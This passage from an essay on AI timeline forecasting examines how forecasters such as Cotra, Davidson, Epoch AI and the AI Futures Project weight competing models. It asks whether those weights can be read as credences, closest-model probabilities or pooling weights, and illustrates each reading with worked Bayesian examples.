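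Cotra set the weights by judgement. She gave 20%, 30% and 15% to the short, medium and long horizon anchors, 10% each to the genome and evolution anchors, and 5% to the lifetime anchor. She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six anchors greatly underestimate the computation needed. This is a share for "none of these", but it doesn't cover the possibility that all six overestimate the computation.

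The weights apply only to the amount of computation required. All six anchors use the same projections of computing prices, spending and algorithmic progress (how quickly the computation needed to reach a given ability falls). Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares those projections with later data. The projections of spending and prices were close, but algorithmic progress was about 200% a year instead of the projected 30%. Moving weight between anchors would not have corrected the 30% projection, because every anchor used it.

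Readers have disagreed about what the weights mean. One commenter on *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, a forum post about the economist David Roodman's review of the report, thought Roodman must object to giving probabilities to conflicting models of the world, and found that objection odd. Someone who replied agreed and took the anchors to be hypotheses, not finished estimates, but pointed out that Cotra could have scaled the evolution anchor down on the grounds that engineers search more efficiently than evolution does. She left the number unchanged and treated it as a soft upper bound. The 10% on that anchor is therefore hard to read as the chance that training will take as much computation as evolution did.

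The model's median date was about 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved to a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She did so partly because training on short-horizon tasks now looked more likely to be enough, which in the model's terms puts more weight on the neural-network anchor that needs the least compute. She had also lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, and AI had progressed surprisingly fast. She made the revision by judgement, without a formula for turning the new evidence into new weights.

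Cotra also writes in the update that her overall view had been "roughly close" to the 2020 model because other ways of thinking about the question gave her little reason to depart from it, though she would have given meaningfully different numbers on a different day. In a later forum comment, she put her median at 2031 or 2032 for a somewhat weaker milestone.

### Updating on 64 years without AGI

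*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), also written for Open Philanthropy, averages models rather than combining them, and its weights come closest to those of BMA. It forecasts *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. The report asks what someone should believe if they went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and have since learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI had not arrived.

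The models on the list are "update rules". In the simplest kind, every calendar year is a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. If a rule starts with a chance of $1/N$ for the first year, then under Davidson's usual settings the estimated chance after $m$ failed years is $1/(N+m)$. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure gives the probability of $n$ years without AGI:

$$\prod_{m=0}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{N+m}\right) = \frac{N-1}{N+n-1} .$$

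A rule's marginal likelihood here is the probability it assigned to the only outcome Davidson uses, 64 years without AGI. For a rule with a 1/300 chance of AGI in the first year, that probability is 299/363, or 82%. After those 64 years, the rule forecasts a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson gives each rule a weight "in proportion to my confidence that it is correct". The starting weights must not reflect the fact that AGI had not arrived by 2020, because the later update accounts for it. The table shows one of the report's examples, in which three rules start with equal weights.

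| First-year chance | Probability given to 64 years without AGI | Weight in 1956 | Weight in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 12% | 33% | 7% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 33% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 94% | 33% | 56% | 1.5% |

With the updated weights, the averaged chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.4%. With the original weights it would have been 9.5%.

The evidence barely distinguishes the last two rules. The odds for the 1/1,000 rule over the 1/100 rule are about 1.5 to 1 after 64 years, and they would never pass about 10 to 1 however long AGI failed to appear. In the coin examples, the odds grew exponentially because the two models' forecasts stayed different. Under both rules, the yearly chance of AGI falls after each year without it, so their forecasts converge and further failures hardly change the odds.

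Davidson's main estimate averages over rules that count trials in different ways. Rules based on calendar years, researchers' working years and computing power each start with a weight of 30%, and the remaining 10% is for the possibility that AGI is impossible. Davidson says he chose these weights by intuition and encourages readers to enter their own. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Less aggressive inputs, including different weights, give 1%, and more aggressive ones give 18%.

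The 10% is the weight on the hypothesis that AGI is impossible. Unlike a share for "none of these", this hypothesis makes a definite prediction, that AGI will not arrive in any year, so Bayes's theorem can update its weight like any other. If it starts at 20%, its weight rises to 23% by 2020 when the only alternative is the 1/300 rule, and to 67% when the only alternative is the 1/10 rule. Davidson found an update as large as the second implausible and took it as a strong reason to prefer first-year chances below 1/20, so judgements about which outputs were sensible also shaped the inputs.

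It is not entirely clear what a "correct" rule would be. Davidson describes the probabilities as reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances. He argues that the framework is useful even if AI research is not literally a series of independent trials.

The report also estimates that after five more years without AGI, to 2025, the chance of seeing it by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. Davidson meant the number as a starting point to be combined with other evidence, and that evidence now far outweighs it. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a "strong update towards shorter timelines" because AI is already speeding up AI research much more than expected.

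### Eight people weight five models

In 2023, Epoch AI reviewed the main timeline models and asked eight staff members to weight them. Each person judged how likely each model's assumptions and methods were to be "essentially accurate". Epoch rescaled each person's numbers to add up to one, then averaged them across the team.

| Model | What it extrapolates from | Chance of the milestone by 2050 | Average weight | Range among staff |
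|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | computation needed to match the brain | 47% | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 |
| Semi-informative priors | failure to build AGI so far | 11% | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 |
| Phase transitions | past jumps in economic growth | 8% | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 |
| Insights-based | the rate of major discoveries in AI | 8% | 0.03 | 0–0.15 |
| Whole brain emulation | progress towards simulating a brain | 25% | 0.03 | 0–0.07 |

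The blend gives a 27% chance by 2050 and a median of 2089. The result depends heavily on whose weights are used. With the probabilities in the table, the staff member who put 0.83 on biological anchors would get about 41% by 2050, and the one who put 0.14 on them would get about 16%.

Epoch justifies the average by splitting the probability of transformative AI over the models' assumptions:

$$P(\text{TAI}) = \sum_k P(\text{assumptions of model } k)\; P(\text{TAI} \mid \text{assumptions of model } k) ,$$

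with each weight as "a proxy for the credence" that its assumptions deserve. This is the same sum as in BMA, with staff opinions in place of posterior probabilities. But Epoch also warns readers not to take the weights too literally as exact credences, and calls them a rough guide to how far the team trusts each model relative to the others. Nor do they necessarily match what the staff believed overall.

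Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 removes any probability assigned to all five models being wrong. Suppose one person thinks each model has a 20% chance of being essentially accurate, and another thinks each has a 10% chance, with a 50% chance that all five are wrong. After rescaling, both people give every model a weight of 0.2.

Epoch treated forecasts by people differently. It asked staff how likely each source was to be well calibrated, meaning that events it calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record, got 0.40. The forecasting site Metaculus got 0.23, Cotra's personal forecast 0.17, the writer Holden Karnofsky 0.12 and a survey of AI researchers 0.08. Epoch then combined these forecasts by multiplying their odds together, each raised to the power of its weight:

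$$\text{combined odds} = \prod_k (\text{odds}_k)^{w_k} .$$

For 2050 this gives odds of about 1.34 to 1, or 57%, and the combined median is 2045. Epoch says it changed the formula because these people had already considered everything they knew, so the task was to pool their information. A model, by contrast, shows what follows from one set of assumptions. Several forecasters can be well calibrated at once, so these weights don't divide a single probability among them.

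### From two methods to one model and back to several

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group that has published several timeline models since 2025 and revised them as AI improved. Its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described AI taking over AI research in 2027. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

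The forecast behind the scenario used two methods to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. One extrapolated the length of the tasks AI could complete. The other estimated how long AI would take to close the remaining gaps after passing a set of benchmarks. The forecasters then gave an overall forecast that adjusted for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics. The model's median was December 2028, but Eli Lifland's own median was 2030, to allow for mistakes nobody had yet found.

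AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced these methods with a single model, which predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. With only one model, there were no weights to set, and the uncertainty was in the model's parameters. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI reaches that milestone when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

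In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used weights again. It used three methods to estimate how capable an AI must be to reach the milestone. The first extrapolates the length of coding tasks AI can do, the second the revenue of the leading AI company, and the third *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

In a simplified version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder around May 2028.

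Each author chose weights for the three methods, and the model mixes the results. Uplift gets the most weight because the level the milestone requires is clearer and the trend looks closer to a steady exponential. Task length is easier to measure than uplift, and revenue is a less direct sign of coding ability. These reasons concern how good an indicator each quantity is, and they don't require one of the three methods to be true.

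*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains how the forecasters then adjusted the model's output by hand to reflect their own views. Lifland again lengthened the forecast to allow for unknown errors, though by less than before. He also lengthened it because a shortage of training data might slow progress. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The mixture has no share for "none of these", but such adjustments serve a similar purpose.

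Kokotajlo hardly changed the model's date but became slightly more confident in it, because all three methods gave nearly the same answer. A mixture can't produce that extra confidence, since mixing three similar distributions gives one about equally wide. Gaining confidence from their agreement requires treating the methods as separate pieces of evidence. Kokotajlo also moved the date one month earlier to reflect a fourth method, which compares events with the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, had found progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this figure to about 75%.

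In November the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI contributed a factor of 1.7 to this speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a factor that high by then at less than 4%.

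One of their responses was to keep the main model but retain only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, which works like a Bayesian update on the model's parameters. The filtered model's median for a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI good enough for a company to replace all its human researchers, is February 2027. The median is later if the simulations must also match an estimate for May 2026.

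They also present five simpler methods, including a toy model by Davidson, with dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. All the authors now expect the milestone to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They name METR's report as the biggest single influence but also cite many others, so they again used judgement to get from the list of results to the overall forecast. They also tried to find what had gone wrong in the main model, considering changes to both its structure and its parameters, but reached no firm conclusion.

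### The meanings these weights imply

Of the weights discussed here, only Davidson's start as stated credences and are then updated by Bayes's theorem. Cotra's also divide up probability, though the evolution anchor is partly a bound. Epoch's formula for the models needs credences, but Epoch describes the numbers as something looser. The August 2026 weights and Muehlhauser's are best understood as pooling weights. This comparison leaves open whether any of these weights can be a credence that a model is true.

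| Forecast | How its authors set the weights | Share for "none of these" | Meaning the weights imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | judgement, then likelihood | none (10% on AGI being impossible) | credence that a rule is correct |
| Biological anchors, 2020 | judgement | 10%, for requirements above all six anchors | credence in a hypothesis, or in one case a soft bound |
| Epoch AI, models, 2023 | average of staff judgements | none | relative trust, standing in for credence |
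| Epoch AI, people's forecasts, 2023 | average of staff judgements | none | pooling weight based on expected calibration |
| Muehlhauser, 2013 | relevance and reliability | none (adjustment afterwards) | pooling weight |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | each author's judgement | none (adjustment afterwards) | pooling weight |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | likelihood-style filter within the main model, judgement across methods | none (overall judgement) | credence in parameter settings, given the main model |

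## Whether a timeline weight can be a credence that the model is true

Suppose a forecaster gives a timeline model a weight of 0.4. On the *credence reading*, the forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that the model is true. On the *closest-model reading*, the forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that it is the closest to the truth, or the most useful, of the models on the list. On the *pooling reading*, the model supplies 40% of the blended forecast, and the weight doesn't imply anything about whether the model is true.

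All three readings allow the same average, but they differ on what should change the weight and by how much. The statisticians and philosophers who developed these readings were not writing about AI, so applying their arguments to timeline models is an inference from statistics.

### Believing that a model is true

The credence reading has the firmest rules. If exactly one of several propositions is true, the chance of arrival by a given date is the sum of each proposition's probability times the chance of arrival if that proposition is true. This is the only way of averaging consistent with probability theory, and Bayes's theorem determines how the weights change with evidence.

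Forecasters often know their models are false, which makes it hard to treat a model's weight as a credence that it is true. Vassend's *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2018) shows that if a scientist's background knowledge implies that a hypothesis is false, its negation must have probability 1 and the hypothesis must have probability 0. A scientist who gives the hypothesis any other probability breaks the axioms of probability.

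The main model in Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy makes AGI more likely in the first year of research than in any later year, which Davidson calls unrealistic. An alternative version requires several separate achievements before AGI arrives, which makes AGI less likely in the early years. The estimated chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, given a first-year chance of 1/300 in the original model and a fixed chance of AGI in the first 100 years. But this version treats the achievements as independent, which Davidson also calls "fairly unrealistic". By Vassend's argument, neither version can have a positive probability of being true, although both may give usable forecasts.

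The best way to treat a weight as a credence is to let the model's label stand for a claim broad enough to be true. The claim "Training transformative AI will take between 10³⁰ and 10³³ operations" is either true or false, and someone can have a credence of 0.4 in it. The claims for the different models must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility.

Published lists of timeline models don't meet those conditions. Epoch AI asked its staff whether each model was "essentially accurate", which can be true of more than one model. Its list included a model of when whole brain emulation will become feasible, which Epoch suggests treating as an upper bound because AI could arrive sooner by another route. That model and the biological anchors model could both be accurate, so someone could coherently give them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7. Rescaling these to add up to one would treat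 the two models as mutually exclusive. In *Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth*, Vassend (2016) argued that an absolute notion of approximate truth is hard to reconcile with Bayesianism, but that comparisons of closeness to the truth can be made compatible with it.

The models must also forecast the same thing. Mattei describes BMA as averaging a quantity that has the same meaning in every model, and Epoch warns that the definitions of AGI or transformative AI differ slightly across its models.

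### A share for models nobody listed

A forecaster who wants to treat a model's weight as the credence that it is true has to reserve some probability for the possibility that none of the listed models is true. Suppose the forecaster reserves 30%, and the evidence puts 95% of the rest on the leading model. The credence in that model is then 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5%. Evidence that only shifts probability among the listed models cannot raise it above 70%.

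Forecasters can easily leave out the share of probability for none of the listed models being true, because they can act on it without writing it down. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) points out that if an analyst may reject a model after seeing the data, the usual arguments for treating the analyst's probabilities as coherent degrees of belief no longer hold. A forecaster whose weights add up to one, but who would drop the whole list after a large enough surprise, does not really believe that one of the listed models is true.

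Once the list includes a share for unlisted models, that share has to be updated on the evidence like any other weight. This requires a rough guess at how probable the evidence would be if some unlisted model were true. Leaving the share fixed also assumes an answer, which is that the unlisted models predicted the evidence exactly as well as the listed ones did on average.

### How little non-arrival can show

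The most obvious evidence about a milestone is that it hasn't happened yet. Three hypothetical models with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 might have given the milestone a 30%, 10% and 2% chance, respectively, of arriving by now.

| Model | Weight before | Chance of arrival by now | Weight after "not yet" | Weight if it had arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
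| C | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

Updating on "not yet" multiplies each weight by the probability its model assigned to non-arrival, giving 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.28, 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36 and 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.196. Dividing each product by their total, 0.836, gives the new weights. Model A's probability of arrival was 15 times model C's, but the odds between them change by a factor of only 0.98/0.70 = 1.4.

If a model gave probability $a$ to the milestone arriving by now, non-arrival can shift the odds against that model by a factor of at most $1/(1-a)$. A 20-fold shift therefore requires the model to have given arrival a probability of at least 95%. Checking every year instead of once doesn't raise this limit, since the yearly factors multiply to the same total.

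Davidson's calculations for Open Philanthropy show the same thing with real models. Two rules that put the chance of AGI in the first year at 1/1,000 and 1/10,000 start with equal weights. After 64 years without AGI, the weights have moved only to 49% and 51%, even though the rules' forecasts for the years up to 2036 differ about tenfold.

The share given to unlisted models changes just as little, unless the forecaster has a firm idea of what those models predict. Suppose unlisted models get 30% of the probability in the example, and the other 70% is split among A, B and C as before. The unlisted share rises to 34% if those models gave no chance of arrival by now, and falls to 20% if they gave a 50% chance.

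Arrival itself would be more informative, as the last column of the table shows, but it happens only once, and too late for the forecast to be useful. This is the one-arrival problem. *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis* (2020) describes a similar weakness in Bayesian priors generally, which is that data offer very little power to check a prior about a single case that nobody can observe directly. The paper concludes that analysts must defend such a prior in other ways and test how much their results depend on it.

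### Trend readings that share their errors

Forecasters can get more evidence by scoring models on trends that lead up to the milestone, such as the length of tasks AI can complete. Suppose two models start at even odds, and twelve readings of a trend each favour the same model by 0.3 nats. If the readings are independent, they add up to 3.6 nats, giving that model odds of about 37 to 1, or a weight of 97%. If the twelve carry only as much information as three independent readings, they add up to 0.9 nats, giving odds of about 2.5 to 1, or a weight of 71%.

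It doesn't take much correlation to lose that much. Suppose the two models differ by a constant amount, the errors in the readings are normal and equally large, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$. Then $n$ readings are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Twelve readings are worth three when $\rho$ is about 0.27. At that correlation, no number of further readings of the same kind is worth more than 3.7 independent ones, so the weight would never pass about 75%.

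It is hard to count the independent pieces of evidence in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast. The forecast uses three methods, based on task length, revenue and coding uplift. According to the AI Futures Project, each method estimates how much *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an automated coder needs, and the same model then projects when AI will have that much. If this projection is too slow, all three dates will be too late. Kokotajlo was struck that the methods gave nearly the same date "independently", but their inputs overlap as well. His estimate of how fast uplift doubles partly defers to Lifland's, and Lifland looked at the results of a simplified uplift model before choosing his own uplift parameters. The forecasters say they otherwise tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, and admit they may have leaned towards their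 existing views without noticing.

The agreement among the three methods is still evidence about the compute needed, because they could have disagreed about it. It is much weaker evidence about the projection they share.

### Using the same evidence twice

Scoring a model on data used to build it is a subtler problem than correlated readings. For example, the AI Futures Project's uplift method takes today's uplift and its current doubling time as inputs. The model will match those two figures even if its account of AI progress is wrong, so the match isn't evidence for the model.

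The size of the error depends on how many parameters were adjusted to fit the data. In a standard regression with known noise, each useless extra parameter raises the maximum log likelihood by half a nat on average. Six of them add three nats, enough to turn even odds into about 20 to 1 in favour of the worse model. A proper marginal likelihood avoids this because it averages the likelihood over a prior chosen before seeing the data. A forecaster loses this protection by building a model to fit a trend they have already read about and then weighting the model by how well it fits.

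Weights chosen by judgment can count evidence twice, even without any fitting. Someone who chooses weights today already knows that the milestone hasn't arrived and has probably seen the same charts as everyone else. If the weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 already reflect the fact that the milestone hasn't arrived, updating on that fact again moves them to about 0.33, 0.43 and 0.23. This error is small, but counting the twelve independent trend readings twice turns odds of 37 to 1 into more than 1,300 to 1.

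### Believing that a model is the closest

The closest-model reading doesn't require any model to be true, so it avoids the problem of models that everyone knows are false. Some model on a finite list must be closest, even if several tie. In an exchange that Gelman reproduces in *Difficulties with Bayesian model averaging*, the astronomer David Hogg says that he doesn't think physicists' models are "True" either, but that Bayesian averaging works well if a scientist's aim is to explain or compress the data. Hogg adds that scientists still have to check and expand their models. Mattei compares the practice with the continued use of Newtonian mechanics, which everyone knows is false but which is still convenient for science.

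This reading also explains concentrated weights. As evidence accumulates, it should become clearer which model is closest, so we should expect that model's weight to end up near 1, even if the model isn't good.

Which model is closest to the truth also depends on how distance is measured. Vassend gives the example of estimating storm winds from air pressure with a straight line, when the true relationship is curved. Someone designing a building cares about the line's largest error, so they can rule out some steep lines in advance. Under a different measure, steep lines can be the most promising. The probability that a given line is closest therefore depends on what the line will be used for.

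The same choice arises with timelines. Suppose a milestone arrives in 2031. One model's distribution had a median of 2030 but was so narrow that it gave 2031 a probability of only 0.1%. Another model had a median of 2036 and gave 2031 a probability of 5%. The first model's median was closer, but the second has the better log score because it gave the actual year 50 times the probability. BMA uses the log score regardless of what the forecaster needs the date for.

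Vassend also objects to the updating itself, in a criticism aimed at Bissiri and colleagues, among others. Unlike a model, the statement "this model is the best one available" doesn't specify how probable the data are if it is true, so it has no likelihood to put into Bayes's theorem. Vassend's solution is to attach the probability to the model itself and rewrite the axioms so that the number means "the probability that this model is closest". The philosopher Jan Sprenger instead interprets it as the probability that the model would be true if one of the listed models were. Vassend argues that the two proposals are equivalent, given matching measures of closeness. Niiniluoto (2021) basically agrees but thinks the technical details need correcting.

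An ordinary posterior weight can differ greatly from the probability that a model is the closest one. Suppose two models of a coin put the chance of heads at 0.42 and 0.6, and 1,000 tosses give 500 heads. With equal priors, BMA gives the 0.42 model a weight of 99.94%. Someone who thinks both models are probably wrong might instead start with a uniform prior on the chance of heads. The 0.42 model is closer, in KL terms, if the true chance is below about 0.51, and after the same 1,000 tosses this person should be only 74% confident that it is below that value. Both calculations are correct, but the 99.94% weight depends on the assumption that one of the two models is true, which the closest-model reading was meant to avoid.

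Forecasters can't rely on a formula that assumes one of the models is true to give the probability that a timeline model is the closest to the truth. They can still judge that probability directly, as people do when they rank models by trustworthiness, but they need to state the purpose for which they are judging the models. A high probability doesn't mean that the model's dates are accurate.

### Checking fit before the milestone arrives

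To learn whether a model is accurate in absolute terms, forecasters have to compare its predictions with outcomes one at a time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes this comparison for people's survey forecasts of a year of AI progress. Forecasters can check a model's predictions for the next year or two in the same way.

The AI Futures Project got such a check in November 2026 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland and colleagues concluded from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given this a less than 4% chance.

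On the credence reading, such a surprise should change the share for unlisted models. Suppose, for illustration, that the forecasters had put 80% on their model and 20% on unlisted ones, and that such a speed-up had a 20% chance under the unlisted ones. Multiplying each share by the chance of the speed-up gives at most 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 for the model and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for the unlisted ones. The unlisted share should then rise from 20% to at least 0.04 / 0.072, or about 56%.

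Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that match METR's new estimate. This is a reasonable way to get new dates from a model, but it hides how unlikely the estimate was beforehand, because the probabilities of the remaining futures are rescaled to add up to 100%. The filtered model fits the estimate by construction, so the fit can't count in the model's favour, and the 4% should still count against it.

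How much it should count depends on how reliable the estimate is. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times. METR writes that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. An outsider therefore can't calculate how probable that evidence was under each model, and must rely on METR's conclusion. If allowing for errors in the estimate raised the two chances in the illustration to 15% and 25%, the unlisted share would rise only to 29%.

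Even a perfectly good model will produce some surprises. A forecaster who checks ten of its unrelated predictions has about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one outcome to which the model gave less than 4%. How well a model seems to fit can also depend on which quantity the forecaster checks. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the pace of its *AI 2027* scenario. In November, the acceleration implied by METR's report was five months ahead of the same scenario.

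Interim checks have a more basic limit, because two models can project the same trends but differ on how far those trends must go. Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20 times, while the median in the full AI Futures Model is 32 times. Measuring today's uplift can't settle which figure is right. The difference hardly matters here, because with a five-month doubling time the two figures are about three and a half months apart. For task length it could matter a great deal, since the forecasters aren't sure that any finite task length corresponds to an automated coder.

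This problem is acute for the biological anchors. Astral Codex Ten describes a report card by John Crox that tested Davidson's 2023 successor to the anchors model against data from 2020 to 2025. Such tests can reveal errors in projections of computing costs or algorithmic progress, but Cotra's six anchors share those projections, so the results give no reason to move weight from one anchor to another.

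### Weights that only blend

The pooling reading avoids most of these difficulties because it doesn't treat the weight as the probability that a model is true. *An objective prior that unifies objective Bayes and information-based inference* (2015) proposes a similar reading for the parameters of a single model, in which the distribution over parameter values is a weighting rather than the probability that a given value is the true one. The paper compares this weighting to *Akaike weights*, which rate whole models by an estimate of how well each will predict new data.

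A pooling weight doesn't have to move towards 0 or 1 as evidence comes in. If one model tends to predict dates that are too early and another dates that are too late, equal weights can remain the best choice indefinitely. Pooling weights can be used even if the models overlap and everyone knows they are false.

The pooling reading lacks a way to find the right weights. Stacking chooses weights by scoring blends on many outcomes, but a milestone provides only one. With a single outcome, the best-scoring blend puts all its weight on whichever model gave that outcome the highest probability. In the three-model example, stacking on "not yet" would put all the weight on model C, which gave a 2% chance of arrival. Scoring each year separately would give the same result if C gave the lowest chance of arrival every year. The method would favour low probabilities of arrival until the milestone arrived,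 then switch to whichever model had given the arrival date the highest probability.

Forecasters could weight each model by how well it predicts yearly trends, but they would then need a reason to think that skill at predicting next year's benchmarks carries over to predicting the date of AGI. So far, that is a judgement too. Without such a reason, equal weights are a sensible default, although even they depend on how finely someone divides the list into separate models.

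The weights also mean little without the formula that uses them. Suppose one model gives a milestone a 2% chance and another gives it 30%. With equal weights, averaging the probabilities gives 16%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. If the weights were credences, the first formula would be the right one, but pooling weights can be used with either. Epoch AI found that its combined timelines were sensitive to the staff's weights and even more sensitive to the choice of formula.

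### The case for keeping credences

The strongest reply to these arguments is that people have to act. A government deciding whether to prepare for AGI by 2030 needs a probability that it will arrive by then. If preparing would prevent harm worth five times its cost if AGI arrived by then, it is worthwhile whenever that probability is above 20%. A government that declines to call any number a credence still has to decide, and it will act as if the probability were either above or below 20%.

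A defender can add that forecasters set these weights by judgment rather than by formula. A forecaster who gives a model 0.5 may already have considered its false assumptions, the evidence it shares with other models and the chance that the list is missing a model. Subtracting more for unlisted models would then count the same doubt twice. This is a good answer to anyone who treats every judged weight as a naive posterior probability.

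It is a better defence of the final forecast than of the weights, though. Brendan Halstead lowered the AI Futures Model's chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and its chance of one by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The new figures were credences about when an automated coder will arrive, and anyone can use them to make decisions, but we can't tell from them how far Halstead trusts the model.

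| Weight on the model | Chance by 2030 if the model is wrong | Chance by 2035 if the model is wrong | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 30% | 50% | 60% and 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 60% and 80% |

With the model's second figure taken as 90%, both rows produce Halstead's forecast exactly, as would many others. They lead to the same decisions today, but new evidence would change their weights by different amounts. A surprise that was five times as probable if the model was wrong as if it was right would lower the weight from 75% to 38% in the first case and from 50% to 17% in the second. Such a weight can be a credence that is updated on evidence only if the forecaster writes down, before the surprise, what they expect if the model is wrong.
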